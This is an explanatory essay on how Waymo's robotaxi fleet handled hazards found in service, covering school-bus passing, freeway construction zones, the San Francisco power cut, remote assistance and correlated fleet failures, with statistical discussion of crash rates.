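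A developer has to watch for hazardous behaviour and for changes on the road that undermine its earlier analysis. A hazardous scenario found in service moves from area 3 (unknown) to area 2 (known), like one found in testing. If its risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, the developer works through the standard's earlier clauses again for that scenario and decides again whether to release the function.

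Unlike cars in development, deployed cars are already among the public while engineers work on a repair, so the developer first has to decide whether they may keep driving in the meantime.

In the United States, outsiders can follow part of this process through recall reports. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the remedy. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo owns its cars and updates them itself, sometimes before it files the report.

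The cases below all concern Waymo, which the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls the "virtually undisputed leader" in robotaxis. They cannot show how other companies compare. Waymo's recall reports on school buses and freeway construction mention neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600, so the cases also cannot show that Waymo breached a standard it had promised to follow. The standards' terms still help explain what went wrong.

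### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With this method, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the path.

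The table follows the case from that release to the latest federal investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary investigation |
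| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the fix |
| 1 December | Waymo receives its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, Texas |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
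| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

No car hit anyone, and the first event, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, had led to no citation. Waymo decided to deploy a fix 38 days after that event and finished updating its cars 18 days later.

Stopped school buses were a known hazard, and driving past one was a known hazardous behaviour. Waymo had apparently missed an interaction between two functions that were each reasonable, giving way to buses and predicting what they will do. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this problem. Earlier miles could not have revealed the fault, because the cars did not yet have it. A test of the new software could also have missed it if the test ended as soon as the car stopped.

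Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after the update. Waymo's recall report attributed 12 citations to the faulty software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) counts 20 in Austin alone by 1 December, so at least eight were not among those 12.

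The same behaviour can have several causes. In the Atlanta incident that NHTSA describes, the car came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, and turned left around it. A fix for waiting cars that set off too early might not help there.

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school travel hours. In ISO 21448 terms, this would have been a temporary restriction of the ODD. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused, a district spokesperson told Community Impact. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January. Bus cameras recorded them, so the evidence did not depend on Waymo's cars detecting their own errors.

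The evidence on whether the fix worked is mixed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened its inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months, much less than the time since the fix, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if their rate had dropped. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

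### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into construction zones 13 times, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car did so on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, after failing to recognise ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

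On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones closing off the adjacent lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

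On 5 November, three Waymo robotaxis entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). It said the incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions.

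Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, and filed another recall on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) says the filing covers 4,488 vehicles and lists 11 incidents in closed lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

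This hazard was known and badly handled. ISO's 2019 edition already included construction sites among the conditions for engineers to consider, and a company that runs cars on American freeways can expect to meet them every day. The triggering conditions may have been less familiar. For example, a car that recognises a closed ramp may still drive between two cones, particularly while avoiding something else. If Waymo's engineers had recorded "construction zone" as a single scenario, fixing the Phoenix problem could have made the whole category look safer than it was.

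Other recalls show that detecting a hazard is not enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that its cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but not stop. A requirement to detect 99% of flooded lanes would not have prevented this failure.

A crash on 8 May 2026 comes closer to an unknown scenario. A police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies takes this account from the second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November. Engineers may well have tested whether the car obeyed hand signals without considering that an officer could be briefly hidden while the instruction still applied.

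### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco's Traffic* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and in some places blocked one another.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

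Suppose ten remote workers can each answer 120 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total, and the fleet normally sends 600. If a power cut raises this to 3,000, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After one hour, a new request would wait 90 minutes for an answer. With twice as many workers, it would still wait 15 minutes. If the cars instead sent 60% fewer requests, or 1,200 an hour, the original ten workers could answer them without a queue forming.

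During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company afterwards announced a fleet-wide software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and training for first responders. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so the cars must make sound decisions without them.

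The cars could usually handle a single dark traffic light, which was a known scenario, but hundreds of cars meeting dark lights at the same time was a different one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks. This could make it harder for a car to reach a remote worker.

When a vehicle cannot complete its trip, the usual fallback is what ISO calls a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces risk. For a single car, that may mean stopping, but many cars stopping in the same streets can make matters worse by holding up ambulances and fire engines. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car independently.

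### Why a fleet can fail together

Different human drivers make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of them meet the same confusing road layout one night, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. About ten will get it wrong, and the number will almost never exceed 25. Suppose instead that 1,000 robotaxis with identical software all meet the same new layout each night, and the software mishandles 1% of layouts. The average is still ten failures a night, but all 1,000 cars fail together on about one night in 100 and none fail on the other nights.

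Real fleets fall between these extremes, since cars approach the same place at different speeds and see different traffic. Even so, Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026 happened on only three days. If they had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on any one day would have been about one in 300,000. The Poisson distribution that ISO uses to calculate test distances assumes such independence. Statistically, the 13 entries may be closer to three events than to 13, and a test fleet that had driven on other nights could have recorded none.

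Cars can develop the same fault without being in the same place. Waymo sent one software release to its fleet, and cars in different cities acquired the school bus fault within weeks. In the power cut, the cars failed together because they depended on the same remote staff.

Identical software also has the advantage that a company can update it quickly across a fleet. Waymo updated every affected car with the school bus fix in 12 days, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers that quickly. A company can also limit the damage from a bad release by sending it to a small part of the fleet first, but this works only if those cars encounter the problem and somebody notices before the rest receive the update. If a fault occurs once per million miles, 50 cars driving 200 miles a day would take 100 days on average to encounter it.

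### Remote assistance as a fallback

Remote assistance lets a car draw on human judgement when it meets something unfamiliar. According to LexisNexis, Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car's software. ISO 21448 covers such help where it can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard, so the safety analysis should include the remote worker's mistakes and delays.

Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that fails to detect a construction zone will not request help with it. Remote assistance is therefore much less useful for unknown hazards that the software treats as ordinary than for situations it flags as unusual. It also requires a working connection and an available worker, and neither is certain in a large power cut.

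The worker then has to give the right answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No", and it drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Stopping and sending the question were both correct. If the car had been programmed to stay put whenever it might be facing an active school bus, the wrong answer would have done no harm, though the car might sometimes have waited unnecessarily.

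If recognition, connection, availability and the human answer each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all four work at once about 96% of the time. In an earthquake, the failures would probably not be independent, because the same event could create unfamiliar scenes, damage the phone network and produce thousands of requests.

After the power cut, Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

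Companies need a plan for emergencies even if their cars become more capable. Staffing for the worst hour of the decade would be expensive, and Waymo could argue that cars which need less help are a better solution. But a company can also estimate how many requests its whole fleet might send in an emergency, rehearse handling that many, and decide in advance when to take cars off the road. Koopman's proposal would require companies to show, before a disaster, that they had prepared in some such way.

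### Good crash rates and repeated surprises

Waymo says its cars have driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver and had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. TNW reported these figures in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). A thirteenfold reduction means about 92% fewer such crashes. Waymo says it uses "statistically comparable human benchmarks", which should account for differences such as where the cars drive.

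The figure comes from Waymo itself, and severe crashes are rare enough to make it imprecise. If Waymo's cars had three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 39, their true crash rate could be anywhere from about four to sixty times lower than the human rate, at 95% confidence. Even a fourfold reduction would be a large improvement.

Deaths are harder to compare. At the American average of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths in 170 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still have a 10% chance of causing none over that distance. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet was safer than the average would take about 222 million miles without a death.

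The Los Angeles Times independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles, the measure the company reports, is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the fleet grew. For example, a fleet that drives five times as far with a 40% lower crash rate will have three times as many crashes.

A good crash rate is compatible with the recalls for a different reason. Most of the failures in these cases caused no crash, so the rate does not include them. Waymo's cars could pass every stopped school bus in Austin without changing the crash rate, as long as they hit nobody. A single crash would not change it much. In the example with three severe crashes, a fourth that injured a road worker would reduce the advantage over human drivers from thirteenfold to just under tenfold. The reduction would be the same if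 that crash injured ten workers, because it would still count as one crash.

How much these failures matter depends on how likely each one is to cause harm. Vehicles entered construction zones or closed lanes 24 times, according to the June 2026 recall and AutoSpies' count for November. If each entry had a 1% chance of causing a severe crash, the 24 would have added 0.24 expected crashes to the three in the example. With a 10% chance, they would have added 2.4 and nearly doubled the total. None of the entries led to a crash, but this shows only that the chance is below about 12%, at 95% confidence, assuming the entries were independent.

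The risk also falls mainly on particular people. Waymo's average covers all its driving, most of it presumably on surface streets, since passenger service on freeways began only in November 2025. A road worker on Route 101 benefits little from the fleet's good record elsewhere if its cars keep driving through the cones. The dispute over net risk described earlier also concerns this difference between total harm and harm to one group. California's regulator took a middle position, banning Waymo's cars from freeways, where the failures had recurred, but letting them keep driving on surface streets.
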